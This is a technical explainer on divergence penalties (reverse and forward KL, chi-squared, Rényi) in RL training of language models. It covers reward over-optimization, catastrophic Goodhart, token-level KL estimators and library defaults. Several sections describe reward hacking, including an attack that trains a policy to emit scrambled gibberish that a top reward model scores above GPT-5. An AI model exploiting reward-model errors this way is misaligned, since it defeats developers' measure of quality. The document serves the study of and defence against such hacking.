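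The paper's own method reached 56.7%. For each training problem, another language model suggests four ways to solve it, and a separate penalty keeps any one of them from being favored over the others. The suggestions alone didn't help, since GRPO with them but without the penalty still scored 43.3%. This makes it more likely that the gain came from balancing the strategies, which none of the standard divergences does.

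### Why the type of reward matters

Whether leaving the support is useful depends on whether the answers that the reference model never gives deserve their high reward. In RLVR they usually do. If "yellow" is the correct answer and the reference model never gives it, a penalty that keeps the policy from answering "yellow" only does harm. Deng and colleagues chose a rule-based reward because policies often exploit errors in learned reward models.

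An AIME answer can pass the check by luck, because answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and the check covers only the final number. Uniform random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the correct answer at least once in 1,024 tries. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a policy with more varied wrong answers has more chances to be right by accident, so part of an increase in pass@1024 may not reflect better reasoning. Luck is less of a concern for the Lean results, because Lean checks every step of a proof.

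A learned reward model could give "yellow" a high score by mistake, and forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and total variation would let the policy assign probability to it just as readily as to a correct answer.

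## Whether reverse KL protects against unseen text with a very high reward

Suppose "yellow" is gibberish that the reward model overrates. Its proxy reward (the reward model's score) is R, but its true utility (the quality the score is meant to measure) is 0. "Red" and "blue" are good answers with a proxy reward of 0 and a true utility of 1. Developers usually don't know how large R can get, because the reward model's training data contained nothing like "yellow". To protect against such text, a penalty would have to work for any R.

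Total variation, Jensen–Shannon and forward KL don't protect against unseen text with a very high reward, because their penalties for moving probability outside the reference's support stay small compared with R as R grows. A policy that always answers "yellow" incurs a total variation penalty of β and a Jensen–Shannon penalty (in the f-DPO form) of 2β log 2, about 1.39β. Its forward KL penalty would be infinite, but the best policy under forward KL has a finite penalty because it gives "red" and "blue" a combined probability of β/R. That penalty is β log(R/β), which is only 13.8 when β = 1 and R is a million.

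The true utility of the best policy equals the total probability it assigns to "red" and "blue". As R grows, this falls to the utility of "yellow" under all three penalties.

A larger β only raises the R at which the problem occurs. Keeping the probability of "yellow" below 1% requires a β of at least 0.99R under forward KL, R under total variation and 1.43R under Jensen–Shannon. Developers would therefore have to know the reward model's worst error before choosing β.

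Reverse KL rules out "yellow" only if the reference model gives it a probability of exactly zero. If that probability is a positive q, the optimal policy outputs "yellow" more than half the time once R exceeds about β log(1/q), so no fixed β protects against an unlimited R here either.

Past the threshold, reverse KL preserves less of the reference model's behavior than forward KL. With q = e^(−20), β = 1 and R = 30, the best policy under reverse KL gives "red" and "blue" a total probability of about 0.00005, compared with 0.03 under forward KL. Reverse KL's advantage is that its threshold rises as text becomes less likely. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the reward model's errors grow as text becomes less likely.

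### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied this trade-off between reward and improbability in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error, and ask how often the reference model's responses get extreme scores. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0, and light-tailed otherwise.

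This definition matches the reverse KL threshold exactly. Let q(t) be the reference probability of a response with a proxy reward above t. Such responses can get most of the policy's probability when t exceeds about β log(1/q(t)). With a heavy tail, log(1/q(t)) eventually falls below any fixed fraction of t, so some reward level passes the threshold for any β. With an exponential tail e^(−at), the threshold is aβt, so a β above 1/a prevents this at every reward level.

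Kwa and colleagues prove a stronger result. If the reference model's proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and reverse KL arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy raises the total probability of rewards above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the expected reward, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

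The table shows the construction with c = 10 for two reference distributions. In the heavy-tailed one, the probability of a reward above t is 1/t². In the light-tailed one, it is e^(−t).

| t | New probability of a reward above t | Reverse KL, heavy tail | Reverse KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

In the bottom row, the heavy-tailed policy gives an extreme answer once in 100,000 responses and otherwise behaves like the reference model. If true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference model can't have much higher utility than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which proxy reward goes to infinity without any gain in utility. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

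This failure differs from the takeover by "yellow" because utility returns to the reference model's level, whereas a policy that always answers "yellow" is only as useful as gibberish. Kwa and colleagues also say that low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that reward and KL are more likely to increase together during training. A real model has a finite set of possible responses, so its rewards have a maximum and an optimal policy exists. As β falls, that policy moves towards the highest-scoring response, so the takeover describes the exact optimum better than this failure does.

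Light tails help most when the error is independent of utility. The optimal policy under reverse KL multiplies each reference probability by e^((error + utility)/β), up to normalization. This factor is the product of e^(error/β) and e^(utility/β), so if the error is independent, the policy's distribution of utility is the same as it would be with a perfect reward model. This is why Kwa and colleagues can prove that expected utility grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided that utility is unbounded and both error and utility are light-tailed.

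They doubt that independence holds in practice, and weaker assumptions don't suffice. In one of their examples, utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with variance 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. Yet selecting for ever higher proxy reward picks out responses from the noisy range, where utility never exceeds 1. (They give its limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1. Either way, it doesn't grow.)

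With total variation, Jensen–Shannon and forward KL, a fixed amount of divergence is enough to move a fixed probability onto the highest-scoring text, however rare it is. If the reward is unbounded, limiting any of these divergences therefore doesn't limit the expected proxy reward, even when the reward's tail is light. The table shows when a limit on each divergence also limits the expected proxy reward.

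| Divergence | A limit on it also limits the expected proxy reward if |
|---|---|
| Total variation, Jensen–Shannon, forward KL | the reward has a maximum |
| Reverse KL | the reward is light-tailed under the reference model |
| Chi-squared | the reward has a finite variance under the reference model |

The chi-squared row follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the rise in expected reward to the reward's standard deviation times the square root of the divergence.

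### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, and so did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify, although one standard estimator was consistent with a light tail. Kwa and colleagues concluded that both models' scores were probably light-tailed, and that this suggests but does not prove that their errors were too.

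Sampling reveals little about very rare text, however, because 16,000 samples mostly contain kinds of text that the model produces at least once in 16,000 responses, for which log(1/q) is below about 10. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring strings by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise Starling's score. The best string they found scored only 2.24 and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a reverse KL of 13.35 and gain about 0.026 in expected reward. They note that the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings.

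A more recent search found much larger errors. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. They trained a language model with reinforcement learning and no KL penalty, but before scoring its output they replaced each token with another according to a fixed table. The language model could therefore keep writing fluent text while the reward model received gibberish.

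| Text | Mean score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Scrambled text before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Scrambled text after training | 43.78 | 100% |

This version of the attack scrambled text with a random permutation of the vocabulary. Another version, which decoded one model's token IDs with a different model's vocabulary, reached 33.64. Both also worked on a reward model from the same series based on Qwen3-8B, scoring 14.81 and 16.86 compared with GPT-5's 8.12.

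The reward model therefore gives most gibberish a low score, and some gibberish an extremely high one. Only the high-scoring gibberish matters for the optimal policy, which puts any probability outside the support on the highest-scoring text there. Such text is hard to find. In the version with two vocabularies, responses cut to 1,792 of their 2,048 tokens still scored below GPT-5's average, at about 7, and only the full responses scored above 30. The attack shows that such text exists, but not that an ordinary training run would find it, since ordinary training starts from fluent text and doesn't scramble it.

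These scores give a rough idea of the β each penalty would need. The gibberish scores 26.3 above GPT-5's answers. If all the reference model's answers scored as well as GPT-5's, forward KL would need a β of at least 26.3 to keep unseen gibberish of this kind at zero probability. A β that large would also prevent most of the useful training. With two equally likely reference answers whose rewards differ by 2, the optimal policy gives the better answer a probability of 0.81 at β = 1 but only 0.52 at β = 26.3.

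Under reverse KL, high-reward gibberish needs a far smaller β to take over. The string that Kwa and colleagues found had a log-probability of about −10 per token. At that rate, 2,048 tokens of gibberish would have a log-probability of about −20,600. At β = 0.1, a common coefficient, they would need a reward lead of about 2,060 to take over. At β = 0.001, the coefficient in Deng and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a lead of 20.6 would be enough. The lead needed is probably lower in practice, because repeated fragments are easier to predict and many similar strings may share the high score.

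### Errors on text unlike the training data

A reward model can also misjudge readable text that differs from its training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured this using a "gold" reward model, based on Llama3-8B, in place of human judges. They trained the gold model on 57,000 preference pairs and used it to label 30,000 examples. They then trained smaller proxy reward models (774 million to 2.7 billion parameters) on those labels, and used the proxies to fine-tune Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model.

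They also trained each proxy model to predict the next token in its own training data. A response counts as unsupported if this predictor gives zero probability to any token in the response. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so in practice the test needs a cutoff. "Support" here refers to the reward model's training data, which may differ from the reference model's support.

Dai and colleagues paired responses from the training runs with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. The proxy and gold models ranked the two responses the same way in 75.9% of the pairs with supported responses, but in only 58.1% of those with unsupported ones (chance is 50%). Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from the training itself, which favors responses that the proxy model overrates.

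Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO) assigns the lowest possible value to every unsupported token and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. In experiments, the gold reward kept rising under BSPO, while most of the other methods, including a reverse KL penalty, eventually raised the proxy reward while lowering the gold reward. BSPO also prevented this fall in gold reward at KL distances where the KL penalty failed to.

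The comparison suggests that distance from the reference model does not reliably indicate where the reward model is accurate. The reward model's training data may contain nothing similar to some text that is close to the reference model, while covering some distant text well. Wu and colleagues similarly attribute over-optimization under reverse KL to sparse preference data, which means the reward model has to score unfamiliar responses.

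Developers can also retrain the reward model on its mistakes, though this corrects only the kinds of errors that someone has found. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes training a policy to find responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly, then adding them to the reward model's training data. That policy writes natural language, so it wouldn't find the scrambled text in Zhang, Huo and colleagues' attack, which they suggest adding to such training.

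### Limiting the divergence instead

A cap on the divergence limits how much probability the policy can put outside the support, whatever R is. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of responses. The set of all unseen responses has reference probability zero, so if total variation is capped at δ, the policy can give that set at most δ. If forward KL is capped at δ, the limit is 1 − e^(−δ), because forward KL is at least −log(1 − ε) when the policy puts probability ε outside the support. If the Jensen–Shannon divergence, in its f-DPO form, is capped at δ, the limit is δ/log 2.

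The expected proxy reward still grows without bound as R does, because even a small probability ε of "yellow" contributes ε · R. But true utility doesn't depend on R, and escape can lower it by at most the escaped probability times the range of possible utilities. If utility runs from 0 to 1, a total variation budget of 0.05 limits the loss to 0.05. In the penalty form with β = 1, the policy would lose all its utility once R passed 1.

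Moving probability among the reference model's responses can also lower utility. A total variation budget of δ limits the combined loss from these moves and from escaped probability to δ times the range of utility. A forward KL budget of 0.1 keeps the escaped probability below 0.095, but changes within the support could add to the loss.

The budget has to be small to be useful. A forward KL budget of 10 lets the policy put 99.995% of its probability outside the reference model's support. A reverse KL budget of 10 would allow at most 0.8% on a string with a reference log-probability of −1,340, such as the one from Kwa and colleagues' search. Total variation limits gains as strictly as losses, so with a budget of 0.05 the policy can't improve utility by more than 0.05.

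Overrated text can also use up the whole forward KL budget. In the colour example, holding forward KL at 0.223 means setting β to 0.8R. When R is 1,000, β is 800, and a response that scores one point higher than another gains only 0.1% in relative probability. The policy answers "yellow" 20% of the time and otherwise hardly changes.

Developers can approximate a reverse KL budget by adjusting β during training to keep the divergence near a target. Kwa and colleagues expect this to leave utility near the reference model's level if errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it gives overrated ones, and how overrated those are. Once the overrated answers score high enough, the policy can raise its expected proxy reward by lowering the quality of its ordinary answers and using the freed KL budget for even more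 extreme scores.

### Capping the reward

If rewards have a known maximum and minimum, developers can choose a β that keeps the policy within the reference model's support. With rewards between 0 and 1, a β of 1 is enough under forward KL and total variation, and 1.44 is enough under Jensen–Shannon.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes a smooth cap on the reward. It subtracts the score of a reference response from the score of the policy's response and applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), to the difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the result is the probability that people would prefer the policy's response to the reference response. The method averages this probability over several reference responses to make it more stable.

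The cap removes most of the advantage of extreme scores. Suppose a typical reference answer scores 17.48, a better answer scores 3 points more, and gibberish scores 43.78. The gibberish scores 23.3 points above the better answer before the transformation and about 0.05 above it afterward. It still has the highest reward, so the cap doesn't stop the policy from leaving the support when β is small. With typical answers at 0.5 and unseen gibberish at 1, forward KL with β = 0.1 still gives the gibberish a probability of 0.8. Under reverse KL with the same β, the gibberish reaches a probability of one half only if the reference model produces it at least once in about 150 answers.

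Bounded rewards can also be hard to optimize safely. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) studies how to select among several sampled answers. It assumes a bounded proxy reward and still finds that reward hacking depends on how much probability the reference model assigns to answers with near-maximum reward.

The cap also has to apply to each response. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping the policy's expected reward would not help with heavy-tailed errors. Once the average is near the cap, the best way to improve the objective is to reduce the KL, and rare answers with extreme rewards can keep the average there with only a small KL. They add that a cap can misrepresent the goal. For example, a trading agent whose rewards are clipped may get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

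### Chi-squared penalties

Chi-squared keeps the policy inside the support, as reverse KL does, but its price for rare text grows as 1/q instead of log(1/q). Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from this. They assume only that proxy reward and true utility have a positive correlation ρ over the reference model's own responses. If the policy stays inside the reference support, then

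gain in utility ≥ (1/ρ) · (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, and each gain is measured in standard deviations of that quantity under the reference model.

The proof starts by standardizing both quantities, so that the proxy reward equals ρ times utility plus √(1 − ρ²) times a noise term uncorrelated with utility. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average noise by at most √χ². Any gain in proxy reward beyond √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) must therefore come from utility.

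For example, let ρ = 0.6 and χ² = 1, so the proxy reward can rise by at most one standard deviation. If it rises by 0.95, utility rises by at least 0.25. If it rises by only 0.7, the lower bound is −0.17, so utility may have fallen.

The bound depends on the policy staying inside the support. If the correlation ρ is measured on "red" and "blue", then "yellow" could have a proxy reward of a million and terrible utility without changing ρ. A penalty with a finite slope therefore cannot provide this kind of guarantee unless developers also limit the reward unseen text can receive.

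Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the chi-squared penalty on language models, using a larger reward model's score as the true reward. The median true reward over five training runs was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with reverse KL, compared with 16.37 for the starting model and 9.16 without a penalty. Most of the benefit came from using either penalty, and the difference between the two is smaller than the standard deviation of the reverse KL runs, which was 0.27. Lambert observes that regularizers beyond the core KL term often disappear from later models in the same line of research, and a gain this small may not be enough to prevent that.

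*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) trains a policy offline on preference data, with a penalty that combines chi-squared divergence and reverse KL. The paper bounds how much worse the trained policy can be than a comparison policy. This bound grows with the statistical error in the data and with how poorly the reference model covers the comparison policy.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, extend the idea to Rényi divergences, a family whose order α controls how strongly large probability ratios count. Order 1 is reverse KL, and order 2 is log(1 + χ²). For orders above 1, they prove that a fixed divergence budget limits the gain in proxy reward even for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. At order 2, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by an amount proportional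 to how far its reward exceeds a threshold, and assigns zero probability to responses below the threshold. Under reverse KL, the multiplier instead grows exponentially with reward.

They tested this by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model with heavy-tailed rewards. They created the heavy tails by raising the magnitude of each score to a power as high as 10, because common open reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts. The relationship between the proxy reward and a stronger reward model's scores was unstable under reverse KL and smoother under higher Rényi orders. The stronger model belongs to the same Skywork series that scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers, so its scores are only a partial check on quality.

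### Adding a small amount of another penalty

Adding any positive amount of reverse KL to forward KL, Jensen–Shannon or total variation makes the slope at infinity infinite, so the best policy stays inside the reference support for every finite reward. But for text that the reference model gives a tiny positive probability, adding only a small amount of reverse KL gives only weak protection.

The table shows the reward at which "yellow" gets half the policy's probability under forward KL with β = 1, both alone and with a small addition.

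| Penalty | q = 0.01 | q = e^(−20) | q = e^(−200) | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.96 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Forward KL + 0.01 × reverse KL | 2.01 | 2.2 | 4 | ∞ |
| Forward KL + 0.000001 × chi-squared | 1.96 | 490 | 7 × 10^80 | ∞ |

The reverse KL term restores the strict prohibition on text with q = 0, but a reward of 4 is still enough to offset the penalty on text with a reference probability of e^(−200). The term would need a much larger weight to give useful protection, and the mixture would then behave much like reverse KL for rare text.

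A chi-squared term with a tiny weight γ is far more selective. It adds about γ/q to the required reward, so it hardly affects kinds of response whose probability q under the reference model is much higher than γ, and it effectively forbids those whose probability is much lower. With γ at one in a million, the term would barely raise the low reward that forward KL requires for an answer that the reference model gives once in 10,000 attempts, but it would still block gibberish that the model would almost never produce. It would also block a correct solution of a kind that the reference model gives once in a billion attempts.

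## Which penalty training from samples enforces

The thresholds worked out so far assume that training maximizes the exact objective. A language model has too many possible responses for training code to compute the divergence exactly, so the code estimates it from samples. The divergence that training enforces then depends on which model produced the samples and how the code uses the estimate, and it can differ from the one a paper names.

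### Samples from the reference model

The simplest way to estimate the penalty is to sample responses from the reference model p and average f(π/p) over them. These samples never include responses outside p's support, so the average omits the off-support term, which is f′(∞) times the probability that the policy π assigns to those responses.

Suppose the policy answers "yellow" half the time and "red" and "blue" a quarter of the time each. Both reference answers then have a ratio of ½, so every sample from the reference gives f(½), and drawing more samples doesn't change the average.

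| Penalty | f(t) used | Average over reference samples | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | t log t | −0.35 | ∞ |
| Total variation | ½ \|t − 1\| | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon (f-DPO form) | t log t − (t + 1) log((t + 1)/2) | 0.085 | 0.43 |
| Forward KL | −log t | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The penalty computed from samples matches forward KL only because the generator −log t has a slope of zero at infinity, so sampling omits nothing. With the generator t − 1 − log t, which defines the same divergence, the computed penalty would incorrectly be 0.19.

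The omission also changes the best policy. In the running example, total variation's threshold for escape falls from β to β/2, and under Jensen–Shannon any positive reward for "yellow" is enough for escape. Reverse KL no longer prevents escape. With t log t, the estimated penalty is lowest when the reference answers keep 1/e of their probability, so the best policy would answer "yellow" 63% of the time even if "yellow" scored no better than "red" and "blue".

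If the slope is finite, subtracting f′(∞) · (t − 1) from the generator fixes this. The new generator has a slope of zero, so the reference average equals the full divergence. For total variation, the new generator is 1 − t when t is below 1 and zero otherwise, which gives the correct 0.5 here. This fix doesn't work for reverse KL or chi-squared, because their slopes are infinite.

With a softmax reference model, "yellow" has some positive probability q, and the average is correct in the long run. But if q is e^(−20), "yellow" appears about once in 485 million samples. The true reverse KL is 9.3, nearly all of it from "yellow", and the average over any practical number of samples would almost certainly still be −0.35.

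DPH-RL uses the starting model's stored answers in this way, but most reinforcement learning methods use the policy's own responses.

### Samples from the policy

A policy that answers "yellow" will sooner or later produce "yellow" in its own samples. Training code usually scores each sampled response with one of three estimators of reverse KL, which the researcher John Schulman described in a blog post:

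- k1 = log(π/p)
- k2 = ½ (log(π/p))²
- k3 = p/π − 1 − log(p/π)

The average of k1 is reverse KL by definition, but single values can be negative and vary a lot. k3 adds p/π − 1, which averages zero under the policy and usually cancels some of the noise. k2 is biased, but only slightly when the two models are similar.

k3 has the right average only if the policy can still produce everything that the reference model can. A policy that always answers "red" has a reverse KL of 0.69, but k3 gives 0.19 on every sample. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, make the same point with two uniform distributions. They also compared a narrow normal distribution with a wide one, where the true divergence was 1.134. In four runs of 10,000 samples, k1 averaged between 1.126 and 1.135, and k3 between 0.66 and 0.98.

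k1 and k3 are both infinite for an escaped response, so the escape would be visible in a training log of either one. But training follows their gradients, which differ.

### The gradient of k3

GRPO adds β times k3 to the loss. The code draws responses from the current policy, holds them fixed, and differentiates k3 with respect to the policy's parameters. For one response, this gives

∇k3 = (1 − p/π) ∇log π

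Averaging over responses drawn from the policy multiplies each term by π:

Σ π ∇log π − Σ p ∇log π

The first sum is zero because it is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. The second sum, with its minus sign, is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(p‖π), because forward KL depends on the policy only through −Σ p log π. So the k3 loss has the gradient of forward KL, although k3 itself estimates reverse KL.

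Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each response and how often the policy gives that response. The gradient of reverse KL includes both effects, but code that holds the samples fixed misses the second. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the same derivation and treat the k3 loss as a bug. (They call KL(p‖π) "reverse KL", the opposite of the usage here.) They point out that the regularization is accidental, because it comes entirely from the term p/π − 1, which was included only to reduce noise. Doubling that term would leave the average of the estimate unchanged but double the strength of the penalty.

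For a response outside the support, p is zero, so the coefficient 1 − p/π equals 1. The penalty therefore pushes against that response with strength β, however improbable the response is, and less strongly against any other response. The reward pushes the other way with strength R.

Since the average gradient is that of forward KL, training settles at the forward KL policy derived earlier, which gives "yellow" a probability of 1 − β/R when R exceeds β. With β = 1 and R = 2, a GRPO run described as using reverse KL would end up answering "yellow" half the time, provided it sampled "yellow" during training.

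### Reverse KL in the reward

The older method, common with PPO, subtracts β · k1 from the reward and treats it as a fixed number. The policy gradient then multiplies ∇log π by log(π/p), which gives the exact gradient of reverse KL. The table compares the two coefficients without the factor β.

| Response | π | p | k3 in the loss: 1 − p/π | k1 in the reward: log(π/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the support | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | ∞ |
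| Almost never given by the reference | 0.5 | e^(−20) | 1.00 | 19.3 |
| Slightly more likely than before | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Almost dropped by the policy | 0.001 | 0.5 | −499 | −6.2 |

Liu and colleagues describe the k3 loss as a first-order approximation of reverse KL, and the third row shows why. The approximation is good while the policy stays close to the reference model, but it fails in the cases where the policy might leave the reference model's support. In the last row, the k3 loss is far stronger than reverse KL, because forward KL penalizes dropped responses. But the policy gives that answer only once in 1,000 samples, so the correction is rare and large. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the k3 coefficient equals the chi-squared divergence of the reference model from the policy.

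Other combinations of estimator and position enforce other penalties.

| Estimator and position | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | reverse KL |
| k1 in the loss | zero |
| k2 in the loss | reverse KL |
| k3 in the loss | forward KL |
| k3 in the reward | reverse KL minus forward KL |
| k3 in both | reverse KL |

An estimator's bias therefore doesn't determine whether it works as a loss. k1 is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence, but using it as a loss only adds noise to the gradient. k2 gives the correct gradient on average, even though it is a biased estimate.

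k3 in the reward is worse than useless. Subtracting forward KL means paying the policy to drop reference responses. A policy that answers "red" 99.9% of the time and "blue" 0.1% has a reverse KL of 0.69 and a forward KL of 2.76, so its penalty is about −2.1β, and the payment grows without limit as "blue" disappears.

### What the experiments found

Tang and Munos tested the k3 loss on a problem with 100 possible responses, where they could compute the optimal policies exactly. Training with it approached the forward KL optimum rather than the reverse KL optimum, and got closer as they used more samples per step. The reference probabilities were all positive and none was tiny, so the test didn't include a case where the policy leaves the reference model's support.

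With language models, the difference between the k3 loss and the correct gradient depended on how far the policy was from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH problems with β = 0.001, and both methods gave about the same reward at each level of KL. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference model that the two directions of KL hardly differed. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one using only the divergence between them. The correct gradient steadily reduced reverse KL, while the k3 loss made little progress. This fits the k3 loss's bounded push, since the smaller model initially writes text to which the larger one assigns low probability.

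Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss, at several values of β. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. They attribute this to bias and variance, and the incentive to drop responses may be the specific cause. Putting k1 in the loss made several runs unstable. The two common choices, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, were stable.

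Putting k1 in the reward gave better models than using the k3 loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's were 16% higher on mathematics and 4% higher on the sciences. Shah and colleagues also measured forward KL during the Qwen runs and found it stayed lower with the k3 loss, as the derivation predicts. They say this doesn't explain the difference in scores.

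Liu and colleagues compared three losses in GRPO with β = 0.5, a strong penalty. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 |

The k1 loss gave about the same scores as no penalty, as expected, since its gradient averages zero. At the same β, the k2 loss kept the policy closer to the reference model than the k3 loss did and gave less variable rewards, but its scores were slightly lower. Those lower scores contradict Shah and colleagues' results less directly than they seem to, because at β = 0.5 the penalty removed much of the benefit of training, and k2 enforced that penalty more faithfully. Shah and colleagues also found that performance fell as β rose.

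None of these experiments placed a high reward on text that the reference model almost never generates. They support the derivation of the gradient, but nobody has shown a policy trained with k3 learning to generate such text when one trained with k1 in the reward did not.

The derivation also affects how to interpret comparisons between divergences. For example, if Deng and colleagues' reverse KL baseline used GRPO's usual k3 loss, it already enforced something close to forward KL, and more of the difference between the methods would have to come from the entropy bonus and other changes.

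### Long responses and old samples

So far each response has counted as a single choice, like "red" or "blue". Real code usually applies k3 to each token separately. Each token's coefficient is then 1 − p/π, where p and π are that token's probabilities given the text before it.

The bound of β therefore applies at every token. Suppose the policy has become nearly certain to write a particular 100-token string of gibberish, and the reference model gives each token a probability of e^(−10). With k1 in the reward, the coefficient on the first token includes the whole string's log-ratio, about 1,000, whereas with the k3 loss it is just under 1. A reward that exceeds the average by more than β would outweigh the k3 penalty at every token, if the code weights the reward and penalty terms equally.

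The token-level loss also differs from forward KL between whole responses, because it averages over text written by the policy rather than by the reference model. If the policy stops opening its answers with a certain word, the loss penalizes the disappearance of that word, but not of the text that used to follow it. Tang and Munos conclude that the resulting update isn't the gradient of any standard divergence between response distributions. Computing k2 token by token has a similar flaw, because it ignores how each token affects the divergence later in the response.

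Large training runs often train the policy on responses that a slightly older version of it wrote. Correcting for this requires weighting each response by how much more or less likely it is under the current policy than under the older one. PPO applies this weighting automatically to a penalty in the reward, but Liu and colleagues report that implementations commonly omit it for a penalty in the loss. Even with the weighting, the penalty can't push against an escaped response that the older policy never gave.

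Shah and colleagues trained with responses up to 5, 10 and 20 updates old. Training became unstable without a penalty but stayed stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. None of their four combinations of estimator and placement has an exactly correct gradient in that setting, so the stability is weak evidence of which divergence the training enforces.

### Offline preference losses

DPO and f-DPO train on a fixed set of comparisons, and the loss for each one is

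−log σ(β [f′(π(a)/p(a)) − f′(π(b)/p(b))])

where a is the preferred response, b is the rejected one and σ is the sigmoid function. No other response appears in it. The f-DPO theorem says which reward an optimal policy implies, but a finite set of comparisons doesn't force the policy to be optimal.

Suppose the data contain one comparison, in which someone preferred "red" to "blue". The table gives the loss at β = 1 for a policy that stays inside the support and one that almost always answers "yellow".

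| Version | Red 0.67, blue 0.33, yellow 0 | Red 0.02, blue 0.01, yellow 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.531 | 0.412 |
| Forward KL | 0.387 | 0.00000000001 |

DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of "red" and "blue", so it is the same for both policies, even though the second has an infinite reverse KL. The objective from which DPO was derived rules out leaving the reference model's support, but the loss that developers minimize does not. The other two versions are worse in this example because their loss falls when the probabilities of both answers shrink by the same factor.

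More annotators wouldn't help distinguish between the two policies in the table. If two-thirds of the annotators preferred "red", both policies would fit the data perfectly under DPO. Comparisons that include "yellow" would help, but no dataset covers every string.

The probability of "yellow" usually stays low because training starts at the reference model. If every response had its own logit, DPO would raise the one for "red", lower the one for "blue" and leave the one for "yellow" unchanged. But in a language model all responses share the same parameters, so lowering the probability of "blue" can raise that of responses that appear in no comparison. The size of this effect depends on the data, the learning rate and the length of training rather than on the named divergence.

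One remedy is to add the negative log-probability of the preferred response to the loss. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from his course on post-training, explains that this keeps the preferred text likely in absolute terms, not just relative to the rejected text. In the example, the added term is 0.41 for the first policy and 3.91 for the second, so under DPO the combined loss is lower for the first. The combined loss still has no term for "yellow", but the added term grows as "red" loses probability.

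### What training libraries use

The open training libraries don't share a default. GRPO's published form puts the k3 estimator in the loss, so that is the first thing to check for in a GRPO recipe. Tang and Munos named Hugging Face's TRL and the Allen Institute for AI's Open Instruct among the projects whose code differentiated a KL estimate in 2025. Lambert reports that Open Instruct in 2026 applies the KL penalty directly in the loss with a fixed β of 0.05, but doesn't say which estimator it uses.

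OpenRLHF has added Liu and colleagues' k2 loss as an option. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward. In verl and SkyRL, the user turns on an option that moves the penalty into the reward, and in OpenRLHF, the user selects k1 and leaves the KL loss option off. These settings are recommendations, not defaults, and the defaults can change between versions. Shah and colleagues also note that Prime-RL seems to have removed its KL loss. A paper that reports only "a KL penalty with β = 0.05" therefore doesn't identify which divergence was enforced. Readers also need to know the estimator, whether the penalty was in the reward or the loss, and the library version.

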